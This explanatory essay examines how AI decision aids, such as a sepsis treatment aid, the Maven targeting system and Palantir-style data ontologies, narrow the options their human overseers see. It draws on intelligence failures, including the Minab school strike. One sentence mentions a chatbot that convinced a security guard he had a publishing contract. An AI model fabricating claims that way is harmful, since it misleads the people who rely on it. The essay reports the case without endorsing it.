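# How AI decision aids shape the options their human overseers consider

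## How a decision aid can limit the person who oversees it

A decision aid is software that provides information or lists, ranks or scores options, while a person makes the final decision. Doctors use decision aids to choose treatments, courts to judge the risk of releasing a defendant, and military staffs to match weapons to targets. The overseer is the person with authority to accept, change or reject what the software proposes. Rules that require human oversight of AI depend on this person.

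*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when engineers built them from elaborate decision trees. Developers have since moved toward systems that learn patterns from data. The paper describes two jobs for such a system in the military. It assembles a picture of the situation from scattered data, and it generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action for the commander. Because both jobs come before the decision, the software can settle much of the matter by determining which information and options the overseer sees, even when the overseer is free to refuse any proposal.

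### From record to choice

Sepsis treatment provides an example of every step. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and intensive-care doctors who treat it must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give or remove and what dose to give of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a decision aid for these choices in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

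Staff first chart the patient's age and sex, other illnesses, observations, medications and earlier fluid and vasopressor decisions, which the software condenses into four-hour blocks. The model receives nothing that a nurse noticed but did not chart. The options come from a fixed grid of twelve treatment plans, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. The model finds past patients with similar records, estimates the risk of death in hospital under each plan, and ranks the plans by that risk.

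Sivaraman and colleagues built three displays that determine which plans the physician sees. One shows the single plan with the lowest estimated risk, another shows the two or three plans with the lowest risk, and the third shows the one to three plans with the highest risk, labeled as options to avoid. On a real ward, the physician's choice would go into the chart and become one of the "earlier decisions" that the model uses at the next step. It could also later help train a new version of the model. The current version was trained on the records of 21,065 patients, and so on other clinicians' past choices.

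Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, follows much the same sequence. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike. The operator compares them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result, all in one interface.

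Gaps at the start of such a sequence are hard to notice at the end. In DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment with AI-generated battle plans, the simulation did not fully model weather. The organizers knew this, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people added airfield closures and delays to the exercise by hand. Without those additions, a participant comparing finished plans would have had no cue that weather was missing.

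### The options that drop out, and what they cost

It helps to give the stages names. Let $F$ be the feasible options, meaning everything the overseer could actually do. A system can handle only those that fit its schema, the fixed list of kinds of things, properties, relations and actions that it can record (commercial data platforms often call this an ontology). Call the feasible options that fit the schema $R$. The system generates some of these, $G$, and shows some of what it generates, $M$, which is the option menu. Each set lies inside the one before:

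$$M \subseteq G \subseteq R \subseteq F$$

The consideration set $C$ contains the options the person actually weighs. These are some of the options in $M$, since people skip items on a menu, plus any feasible options the person adds from their own knowledge. $C$ therefore does not fit neatly into this nest of sets.

Real systems also propose things that nobody can do. In one Air Force exercise covered by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools wrote ten attack plans in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. *Choice via AI* (2026) presents an economic model of AI advice in which the adviser may overlook options on the person's menu and may also recommend options that were never on it. The definitions above leave out unworkable proposals because, although they waste time, they cannot improve the best option the overseer can carry out.

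The loss is the value of the best feasible option minus the value of the best option considered:

$$L = \max_{x \in F} v(x) - \max_{x \in C} v(x)$$

Here $v(x)$ is what option $x$ is worth by the overseer's own aims, with the facts known. Suppose five options are feasible.

| Worth | Fits the schema | Generated | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | no | no |
| 8 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes |
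| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The overseer studies the menu, adds nothing, and correctly picks the option worth 6. The best available value had already fallen from 10 to 8 at the schema and from 8 to 6 at the generator, so each accounts for 2 of the total loss of 4. The approval record still looks flawless, because the overseer was offered three options and took the best one. Assuming the system ranked the menu correctly, there was also no override, meaning a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. An auditor who reads only that record will conclude that the overseer is competent and the tool is reliable.

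The even split of the loss follows the order of the steps, but repairs won't necessarily recover the loss in equal parts. A better generator working inside the old schema recovers 2. A wider schema recovers all 4 if the generator then produces the option worth 10, and nothing if it does not. $L$ also compares the overseer with an ideal that no unaided person meets either. Someone without the software who thinks only of the options worth 5 and 3 loses 5, so the aid is an improvement for that person despite its gaps. To find out whether an aid limits people, researchers have to compare the options people consider with it and without it.

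### Why choices alone do not expose the gap

In economics, the standard theory of revealed preference holds that if somebody chooses $x$ when $y$ was available, that person prefers $x$ to $y$. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that this assumes the person noticed $y$. For example, a search engine user may pick the best result on the first page without seeing a better one on the second.

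In the attention filter model, a person chooses the best option in the consideration set, which contains only the options they notice. The model's one condition on how this set forms is that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what the person notices. Formally, if $S$ is the set of available options and $\Gamma(S)$ is the set the person notices, then $\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus x)$ whenever $x \notin \Gamma(S)$. A $\Gamma$ with this property is called an attention filter. The condition is mild, and holds both for someone who doesn't know that anything is missing and for someone who deliberately limits the search because inspecting options takes time or effort.

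A supermarket example shows how badly choices can mislead. A shopper ranks four products, from best to worst, $t$, $x$, $z$, $y$, but walks down only the first of two aisles, each of which holds two products. The store puts $y$ and $z$ in the first aisle whenever it stocks them, never puts $x$ beside $y$ because their boxes are too big to fit together, and gives $t$ only leftover space. While the store has $y$, the shopper never buys $x$, and if $x$ and $y$ are the only products in stock, the shopper buys $y$. A rule that infers welfare directly from purchases would wrongly conclude that $y$ serves this shopper better than $x$, even though the shopper prefers $x$.

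Changes in the stock reveal the shopper's preferences. With all four products in the store, the shopper buys $z$. If the store removes $y$, $x$ moves into the first aisle and the shopper buys $x$ instead. Removing an unnoticed product could not have changed the purchase, so the shopper must have seen $y$ and preferred $z$. If the store then removes $z$ as well, the shopper switches to $t$, so the shopper had seen $z$ and preferred $x$. The shopper therefore prefers $x$ to $z$ and $z$ to $y$.

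Masatlioglu and colleagues note that if a person's choices are perfectly consistent, with no such switches, an analyst cannot tell from them whether the person surveyed every option or only ever noticed the one chosen. A decision aid's log gives even less information. The outside observer in their model knows the full set of available options, whereas a log of menus and approvals covers only what the system displayed. In the example above, the option worth 10 does not appear in the log.

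### Arrangement, automation bias, persuasion and absence

Most writing about menus concerns their layout. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) uses the term choice architect for anyone who organizes the context in which other people decide. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their number, order, labels and default (the option that takes effect if the person does nothing). The paper opens with an imaginary school cafeteria whose director finds that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at either end of the line. The director cannot avoid being a choice architect, because the food has to go somewhere. Even arranging it at random would leave the children at some schools with worse diets than at others.

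The same chapter contains a distinction that matters more for decision aids, between choosing which options to offer and choosing how to present them. In a restaurant, the chef decides what the kitchen will serve, and somebody else designs the printed menu. A well-designed menu doesn't help a diner who wants a dish the chef never cooked. In a decision aid, schemas and generators have the chef's role, because they determine which options the overseer is offered.

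An absent option is also different from automation bias, although people often confuse the two. Automation bias is the tendency to act on a system's wrong suggestion without checking it (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes people who favor an automated recommendation over their own judgment even when better, contradictory information is available. Persuasion is different too, because the overseer can see the better option, but the system's arguments or framing have changed what they believe about it. A system might also change what the overseer wants, which is a preference shift.

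A rough way to distinguish missing options, automation bias and persuasion is to show the overseer the better option. If the overseer takes it at once, the problem was that it was missing. If it was already on the screen and the overseer followed a wrong recommendation despite having better information, the problem was automation bias. If the overseer considers it carefully and now sincerely thinks it is worse, persuasion is a likely cause. These cases can overlap. An overseer who would have thought of the missing option without the aid, but stopped searching because the list looked complete, has made an error of omission about an absent option.

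The remedies differ too. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations of a system's output often fail to improve accuracy, and that people become less complacent when they put more effort into verification. More verification is a sensible remedy for automation bias, but it would not help in the five-option example, because checking the menu carefully would confirm that 6 is the best value on it.

In the sepsis experiment, 228 US critical care physicians could choose any plan on a grid, but the software's suggestions still influenced their choices. Physicians shown two or three options chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for physicians deciding without AI. The quality of their decisions barely differed, with 47.9% matching a plan that experts had rated optimal, compared with 47.1% without AI. Showing a single recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched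 it from 8.0% to 26.8%. Physicians in this group chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the recommendation would have yielded 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many chose a neighboring plan on the grid, which was often optimal. Their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the aid seems to have changed which plans physicians chose without clearly changing how good their choices were.

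This is evidence about attention and reliance. The experiment cannot measure what is lost by limiting physicians to the grid's options, because physicians with and without the aid used the same grid. The grid has no cell for draining an abscess or changing the antibiotic, which is a reasonable limit for a tool that covers only fluids and blood pressure.

### Why somebody has to narrow

This doesn't mean a decision aid should list every option. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that in DASH 2, an earlier round of the experiments, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading the solutions to one problem at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, while the physicians in the sepsis study spent a median of 106 seconds on a whole case. Masatlioglu and colleagues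 cite Herbert Simon's observation that considering every possible alternative is as hard as comparing them all. A person who weighs the effort of examining more options against the likely gain will rationally leave some unexamined.

Researchers have begun to treat the number of options a decision aid shows as a design choice. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models how many options to show a person when considering each one takes effort. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) restricts which actions the person can take and reports that this improves their sequential decisions. In its formal setup, the person observes the situation directly, while the software chooses the permitted actions from a description that may leave out details. The risk is that a detail only the person can see has no influence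 on which actions remain available.

Human advisers also narrow the options, and they don't do it neutrally. Thaler and colleagues note that the treatment a man with prostate cancer chooses depends strongly on the type of doctor he sees. Some doctors specialize in surgery and others in radiation, but none specialize in waiting. It is therefore useful to ask of a decision aid who narrows the options, by what criterion, and whether the overseer can tell. The sepsis aid narrows them by estimated mortality, and a physician who sees the whole grid can tell which plans the software didn't mention, whereas an overseer given only a list of three courses of action can't tell what was left out.

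People are not good at noticing what is missing from a list. Some of the evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, *Fault Trees*). When someone removes major categories from a fault tree, readers should move the missing share of the probability to "all other problems," but they move too little of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew the subject well adjusted more for the missing categories than people who did not, but still not enough.

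## Data schemas: what a system can record and act on

The schema excludes some options before the software generates or ranks any. Tom Gruber, the computer scientist who popularized the word "ontology" in AI in the early 1990s, wanted to give AI systems a common vocabulary so that they could share knowledge. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) quotes the assumption behind that work, which is that for an AI system, "what exists is that which can be represented." Gruber was describing computer programs, but the same assumption starts to apply to an office when it runs its casework through such a program.

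### How a list of types becomes a limit on action

Palantir, the company behind Maven Smart System, also sells a general data platform called Foundry. Palantir's *Core concepts* defines the four main parts of a Foundry schema. An object type is a kind of thing or event, such as a flight. A property is one of its characteristics, such as the destination. An object type works much like a spreadsheet, with a row for each object and a column for each property. A link type is a relationship between two object types, such as passengers and flights. An action type is a set of changes that a user can make in one step.

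Designers choose these types, and engineers then map data from the organization's existing systems onto them. According to Palantir's *Ontology architecture*, one service holds the definitions of all the types, and another handles every search, filter and count that applications run on the objects. Those searches therefore can't find a fact that matches no property. Changes are limited in the same way, because an action can create, modify or delete objects and links of existing types, as Palantir's *Rules* explains.

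In Palantir's tutorial *Use actions in Workshop*, the reader builds an action that changes a flight's destination, and the software generates the user's form from the action's definition. The tutorial then adds a check that the new destination consists of exactly three capital letters, like the airport code EWR. This is a sensible way to catch typing errors, but it also prevents users from using the form to divert a flight to an airfield that has no three-letter code, even if that is the best place to land.

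Some checks limit what overseers can do when they disagree. In Palantir's training exercise *Adding Action Security & Submission Criteria*, the reader adds a check that stops users from using an action to change the priority of any alert with a risk score of 25 or more. A user who thinks the score is wrong can't use that action to lower the alert's priority.

AI agents work within the same definitions. Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)* describes a connection that lets outside agents read objects, query data and execute predefined actions. A separate product offers more than 70 tools for changing the types, but it cannot write data about actual cases. An agent that handles cases through the first connection therefore cannot add a missing remedy.

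Microsoft's Fabric platform follows the same pattern: designers define entity types, properties and relationships, then bind them to the organization's data. Users can type questions in ordinary language, and the software converts them into structured queries that follow the published definitions. Microsoft says that its question-answering agent uses the ontology as a "map of the enterprise", and that another agent, which monitors the business and acts on its own, builds its playbook from the ontology's definitions, rules and actions.

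### A housing file with three fields and three actions

Suppose a housing office gives its caseworkers a decision aid with two object types, Tenant and Tenancy. A tenant has one property, monthly income. A tenancy has two properties, arrears (unpaid rent) and eviction risk (a model's estimate of the chance that the tenancy will end in eviction). The caseworker can take three actions. "Warn" sends a letter, "refer" books an appointment with a debt adviser, and "evict" starts court proceedings.

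Ana and Ben each earn $1,900 a month and owe $1,200. Ana owes it because a benefit payment is late, and the benefits agency has confirmed that the money will arrive in three weeks. Ben owes it because his rent has risen beyond what he can pay. Their records are identical, so any model $f$ that reads only the record must give them the same score:

$$\text{record}(\text{Ana}) = \text{record}(\text{Ben}) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\text{record}(\text{Ana})) = f(\text{record}(\text{Ben}))$$

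A more accurate model can't fix this, and the usual checks won't reveal it. Suppose 100 tenants have this same record, and 30 are in Ana's position and will keep their homes, while 70 are in Ben's and will be evicted. A score of 70% for all 100 is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of them are evicted. An auditor would approve the model, although a field for pending payments would have let it give Ana's group 0% and Ben's group 100%.

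| What the caseworker learns | Where it fits in the file | Suitable remedy | Available action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed benefit payment is late | Nowhere | Wait three weeks | None |
| The tenant is withholding rent over a broken boiler | Nowhere | Repair the boiler | None |
| The tenant could pay off $100 a month | Nowhere | Repayment plan | None |
| The office credited a payment to the wrong account | Only as a corrected arrears figure | Correct the account | None |
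| The tenant has several other debts | Nowhere | Debt advice | Refer |

The caseworker can still wait by doing nothing, but the file will then show a high risk score and no action, just as it would if the caseworker had neglected the case. A supervisor who reviews such cases may push the caseworker to press one of the three buttons.

The caseworker can also phone the repairs team. A schema limits what people can do through the software, so it constrains them more when more of their work has to go through it. An AI agent with access to only these three actions could not call the repairs team. Updating Ana's file would not help either, because every entry in it is current. Outdated records are a different problem, as in the case of a military target record for Minab, Iran.

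### What one more field or action takes

Adding a field for pending benefits is technically simple. Palantir's *The Ontology And Data Type Updates* describes such additions as mostly unproblematic, since an engineer adds a column to the data, maps it to a new property, and has nothing else to repair. Outside the software, the office has to decide whether "pending" includes claims that the agency hasn't approved yet, and then get the information from tenants or the agency. The risk model won't use the new field until developers retrain it on past cases in which somebody filled it in, and at first there are no such cases.

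Adding a new action takes more work. To offer repayment plans, the designer first creates a Repayment Plan object type, with an amount, a start date and a number of installments, and links it to Tenancy. An administrator then defines what the action creates, what the caseworker must enter and who may submit it, and an application builder adds a button. In Palantir's system, only members of an administrators' group can create or edit action types, although other users can apply them. A caseworker who notices that an option is missing will often have to ask someone else to add it. A manager also has to approve offering repayment plans, and the billing system has to receive each plan so that it stops sending the tenant warning letters.

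Ana needs both changes. With only the new field, her caseworker can see that money is coming but still has to choose among warning, referring and evicting. With only a new action, such as "pause for three weeks," the caseworker can help her, but the software lacks the information to recommend a pause for her and not for Ben.

Some schemas resist even one addition. Keet (2021), in *Bias in ontologies*, tries to add robots to Genet, an ontology that represents ethical theories for use in robots and other software agents. Genet recognizes four kinds of beings or things that can matter morally: humans, nature, non-human animals and other sentient beings. It also states that this list is complete:

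$$\text{Patient} = \text{Human} \cup \text{Nature} \cup \text{Animal} \cup \text{OtherSentient}$$

If a designer adds robots as a kind of patient and specifies that they are not humans, nature or animals, the software deduces that robots are sentient, because that is the only category left. If the designer also specifies that robots are not sentient, the software concludes that the class of robots can have no members. The designer's only other option is to rewrite the original definitions, which makes the new version incompatible with Genet. The housing office would have a similar problem if its schema classed every tenant in arrears as either unable or unwilling to pay, because a tenant whose payment the office had misplaced would have to be recorded as one or the other.

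### Where the categories come from

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, is the classic study of such choices. It examines the International Classification of Diseases, racial classification under apartheid in South Africa, and a list of nursing tasks that researchers in Iowa drew up for hospital records. Bowker and Star argue that every category favors some points of view and silences others, and that people stop noticing categories that have become part of routine work.

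The nursing list shows that adding categories can have drawbacks. Hospital records had left out much of what nurses did. The list made this work visible and comparable, but it also made nurses easier to monitor and control. Extra fields in Ana's file would have a similar drawback, since each one that helps the caseworker understand her also gives her landlord more information about her life.

Keet sorts the sources of bias in ontologies into eight types.

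| Source of bias | Example from Keet |
|---|---|
| Philosophical | Whether abstract things exist |
| Purpose | Recording ventilation as a treatment, a yes-or-no field or a search term |
| Scientific | Whether a virus is an organism |
| Level of detail | "Government building" for both a state hospital and a military base |
| Linguistic | One English word, "river," where French has *fleuve* and *rivière* |
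| Socio-cultural | An online-shopping ontology in which customers who pay on delivery can only use cash |
| Political or religious | "Terrorist organisation" as the label for an aggrieved group |
| Economic | Whether obesity is a disease, which affects who pays for treatment |

Keet then examined three ontologies that separate groups had built for COVID-19 data in 2020. All three showed socio-cultural and political or religious bias, but none showed economic bias. CODO, which records patient cases, let users enter a spouse but no other infected family member. COVoc, which helps researchers sort scientific papers, had "male" as its only biological sex. CIDO counted drugs in clinical trials as COVID-19 drugs, and defined COVID-19 drugs as treatments for the disease. A search for COVID-19 drugs that used CIDO would therefore have returned hydroxychloroquine, which does not treat the disease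 effectively. The person searching would see only this result and not the steps that led to it, each of which is logically valid.

When the right category is missing, people also pick the nearest available one. Keet imagines an Irish user who labels a walk-through testing center as a drive-through because CIDO has no better option. In the housing office, a caseworker might press "refer" for the boiler dispute. The office's statistics would then show a growing need for debt advice, and a manager who relied on them might hire another debt adviser instead of a plumber.

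This evidence shows that working ontologies contain such gaps. It shows less clearly how much harm the gaps do, because Keet judged three early ontologies and mostly inferred the consequences from how searches work. Keet does support one example with data, citing a comparison of two editions of the American psychiatric manual in which the newer criteria yielded more cases of alcohol use disorder from the same data.

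### When need becomes a predicted cost

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system exercises authority before anyone decides anything, because it helps set the question that people will decide. The system may measure a person's need by the cost it predicts for that person, reduce merit to a score, express risk as a probability, and turn an opportunity into a cutoff that applicants have to meet. People then face choices that look meaningful while losing some of their ability to form, question and revise their own aims. Ji calls this the illusion of opting, and says it can arise even when there are plenty of options.

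The paper is conceptual and contains no data, so its claims need separate tests. Its claim about need and cost has strong support from US health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The choice of what to predict can therefore greatly change who gets help.

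Ji offers no comparable case for merit. The Palantir and Microsoft documentation partly supports the claim that systems determine which possibilities institutions recognize. It shows how this could happen, but not how often organizations leave out a remedy that people need. The claim about weakened agency remains untested. Researchers could test it by asking tenants with similar problems, at offices with and without the software, which options they could name and which they had tried. Ji's opening case, a security guard in China whom a chatbot convinced that he had a publishing contract, is about fabrication and has little to do with categories.

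Offices reduced people's needs to categories long before AI, as Bowker and Star's examples show. Software lets an office enforce those categories more strictly. A clerk can write "boiler broken" in the margin of a paper form, but an online form can refuse an entry that doesn't match the expected pattern.

Ji identifies a person whom research on human oversight tends to neglect, the subject of the case. A caseworker can work around a poor set of options, but Ana may never learn that the file has no place for her explanation, or that a category in it determines whether she can get a service.

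### What a shared schema makes possible

One good reason to use these systems is that the alternative is usually separate files, each with its own schema. Palantir's *Ontology design* gives the example of a company whose sales, support, finance and marketing teams each keep their own version of the customer, so nobody can easily see every contact the company has had with one person. A single Customer type with links to sales, support tickets and invoices makes that possible.

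The same approach would help the tenant with the broken boiler. The repairs team probably has the complaint in its own system. If designers link repair requests to tenancies, the caseworker can see that the tenant stopped paying a week after the boiler failed, and may add a repair to the options they consider. With the old arrears file, a repair would not have come up. Palantir's example is design advice from a vendor, though, and doesn't measure how often this happens.

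Structured actions also make decisions easier to audit. Palantir's *Action log* describes a record of who took an action, when, and which objects it changed. Administrators can also have the log store context, such as a tenancy's risk score when the caseworker sent a warning. An auditor could then check whether caseworkers treat similar tenants alike, which is hard to do from phone calls and handwritten notes. But the log covers only edits that people successfully submit through defined actions, so it would not show that a caseworker had wanted to offer Ana a three-week pause.

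A short list of actions is also a safety measure when the user is an AI agent. A housing office could let an agent read files and send warnings but not start an eviction. This omission is deliberate, and its drawback is a slower process, as long as a person can still start an eviction.

Designers can revise a schema. If a change would break something, Palantir's software blocks the designer from saving it until they choose what to do with users' earlier edits, according to Palantir's *Manage schema changes*. Designers can reverse this step later. In an older storage system, which Palantir planned to retire after June 30, 2026, such changes were discouraged because they could erase users' edits. Microsoft promotes its product as one that business experts can revise themselves with visual tools, while the IT department approves the changes.

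### Why revision is slow in practice

Changing an existing field is harder than adding one. Suppose the housing office wants to replace "arrears" with separate fields for undisputed and disputed debt. Caseworkers have corrected the old figure by hand in many files, and someone has to decide which new field each correction belongs in. Every screen, filter and report that uses "arrears" has to be checked, and so does the risk model. Palantir's *Edit object types* warns that such edits can break applications and disrupt people's work.

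Designers therefore have good reason to avoid changing a working schema. Palantir's *Ontology design* recommends keeping core types stable once they are in use and adding new linked types around them. This protects everyone who depends on the core types, but it also means early choices tend to last. According to the guide, unclear names and meanings are hard to fix later.

Other advice favors short lists. Palantir suggests including a property only if someone would need to see, search or filter by it, and treats more than ten action types for one object type as a warning sign. This reasonably discourages columns of technical timestamps and separate actions for changing an employee's first and last names. But a designer in the rent department could also decide that nobody needs the condition of a boiler. Palantir's remedy is to involve several departments in the design, but tenants don't belong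 to any of them.

Agreement among those departments may now take longer than the technical work. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes an AI tool that generates object types, links and actions from a written request, and a process for reviewing changes before they go live. Microsoft's ontology tools became generally available in 2026. In LeMagIT's *Ontologies et agents IA* (2026), the electrical distributor Sonepar warns that building the ontologies is still an organizational challenge. An AI tool can write a definition of "pending benefit" in seconds, but the rent team, the finance team and the benefits agency still have to accept it.

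Free-text notes can delay revision further by giving staff a way to work around a missing field. Ana's caseworker types "benefit confirmed, due in three weeks" into a notes box, where the next person who opens the file can read it. The note doesn't affect the risk model if the model's only inputs are income and arrears, nor does it affect a filter for high-risk tenancies or a monthly report. The caseworker has recorded the fact and may feel no need to request a new field, while the designer, who looks at reports, sees no demand for one. It is an open question how often this happens in real offices.

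Language models make notes more usable by software. Palantir's summary describes tools that extract structured data from text, as well as chatbots that consult documents before they answer. An extraction tool can fill a "pending benefit" field only after somebody has created that field. A chatbot that reads the note directly could tell the caseworker about the payment, but it can still take only the actions its designers have given it.

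Language models also habitually use categories that nobody wrote down as a schema. When Haghighi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it drew a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. The result was much the same when the prompt added that the user was from Iran. The researchers present this as an exploratory exercise, not a representative test. They also found that other ways of describing the world stayed relatively hidden in chatbots' answers even when the training data contained them. There is no list of a chatbot's categories for a caseworker to request, as there is for the fields in the housing file, which an administrator can provide.

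## Intelligence failures: stale records and explanations nobody raised

A record can mislead people even when it has the right fields. The entry may be years out of date, or the reader may already have an explanation in mind that makes a wrong entry look right. Intelligence agencies had both problems long before they used AI, and official inquiries have examined some of the resulting failures in detail.

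### How a first explanation selects its evidence

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, brought together psychological research on such errors in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He argues that analysts need a mindset, a set of expectations that helps them make sense of incomplete information. Mindsets form quickly and change slowly because people fit new information into the picture they already have.

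Heuer describes an experiment in which people watched blurred photographs gradually come into focus. People who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognize it than people who started with a clearer one, because their early guesses made it harder to see what the picture showed. Analysts who follow a country for years are in a similar position because they form their first views when information is poor. Heuer notes that a newcomer sometimes sees what experienced colleagues have overlooked.

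The first explanation also affects which facts seem to be evidence. Analysts look for facts that bear on the explanation they have in mind, and an ambiguous fact that fits it feels like confirmation. Heuer recommends asking whether a fact makes one explanation more likely than another. A high fever shows that somebody is ill, but it is little help in deciding which illness the person has. For two explanations $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $E$, the rule is:

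$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If $E$ is equally likely under explanations $A$ and $B$, it leaves their relative odds unchanged. An analyst who has never thought of $B$ can't make this comparison, and may count $E$ as support for $A$.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year.

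The agencies never seriously examined the possibility that Saddam Hussein had given up the weapons but still behaved as if he had them. According to the Survey Group, he wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions but also wanted Iran to believe Iraq might still be dangerous. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, so it later struggled to prove they were gone.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that analysts shared an assumption that Iraq had active weapons programs. They treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down evidence against the programs. The agencies had formal ways to challenge assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the opposite case, but did not use them. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not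 have the weapons.

In one example from the commission's account, analysts associated a type of tanker truck with the movement of chemical weapons, and in 2002 they saw more activity around these trucks in satellite images. They gave too little weight to innocent uses of the trucks, such as fire safety. They also failed to recognize that the apparent increase could have come from satellites photographing the sites more often.

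In a dispute over aluminum tubes, by contrast, analysts did raise the alternative, but it didn't prevail. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely meant for conventional rockets, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The experts were right, but the estimate's main text presented the CIA's view as its conclusion.

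Several things made the idea of a disarmed but evasive Iraq hard to take seriously. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons program from inspectors until 1995, and US agencies had underestimated its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors left in 1998, so the agencies had little new information that might change their view, and they wrote the estimate in less than three weeks. It also seemed odd that a ruler facing invasion wouldn't do everything possible to prove he was harmless.

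An example with invented numbers shows how the missing explanation would have changed an analyst's conclusion. Suppose an analyst starts with two equally likely explanations: Iraq has weapons, or it has disarmed and will cooperate. The probability that Iraq would obstruct inspectors is 90% under the first explanation and 10% under the second. When Iraq obstructs them, the analyst becomes 90% sure that it has weapons. A second analyst also considers that Iraq may have disarmed but want to seem armed, in which case the probability of obstruction would also be 90%. If this analyst starts at 40% for weapons, 40% for cooperation and 20% for bluffing, the obstruction raises the probability of weapons to only 62% and that of bluffing to 31%.

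Weapons are still the best guess, however. In a 2006 review of the inquiries into the real case, the political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the right answer, because the available evidence made weapons the more plausible explanation.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's southeast. The staff knew the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children.

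Satellite images show how the building had changed. It once belonged to the neighboring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. Watchtowers had disappeared, the school had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

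The evidence also points strongly to the United States. The Post had eight munitions experts review a video that appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Officials told several news organizations in March that a preliminary military investigation had found US forces responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran and later conceded that an American mistake was possible. By June, the US government had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not formally admitted harming civilians, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties.

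Counts of the dead vary. Iranian officials gave several figures, including those in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) and *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen). *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the upper end of the Airwars range.

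| Who counted | Total dead | Children or students | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Not given | 150 | Ali and Stewart |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of the dead | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media, later figure | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 | Airwars |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 | Associated Press |

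Airwars's minimum is the best supported because its researchers identified all 157 people by name. The state media figure of 168 children may be a misreading of an earlier report, in which 168 was the total for adults and children.

### How the building stayed on the target list

Almost everything known about what went wrong inside the US military comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They agree that the military used old information. The New York Times reports, citing people briefed on the investigation, that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, data that labeled the school as a military target. Central Command's officers then used outdated data from the agency to create the strike's coordinates.

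Sources disagree about what the military thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory and approved for a strike. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and didn't know whether US forces had confused the two buildings or missed their target.

The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. A person familiar with the process, who was not certain which agency was responsible for the Minab site, told the Post it was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA itself.

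An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, adding that the people who prepared the targets did not know the building was a school.

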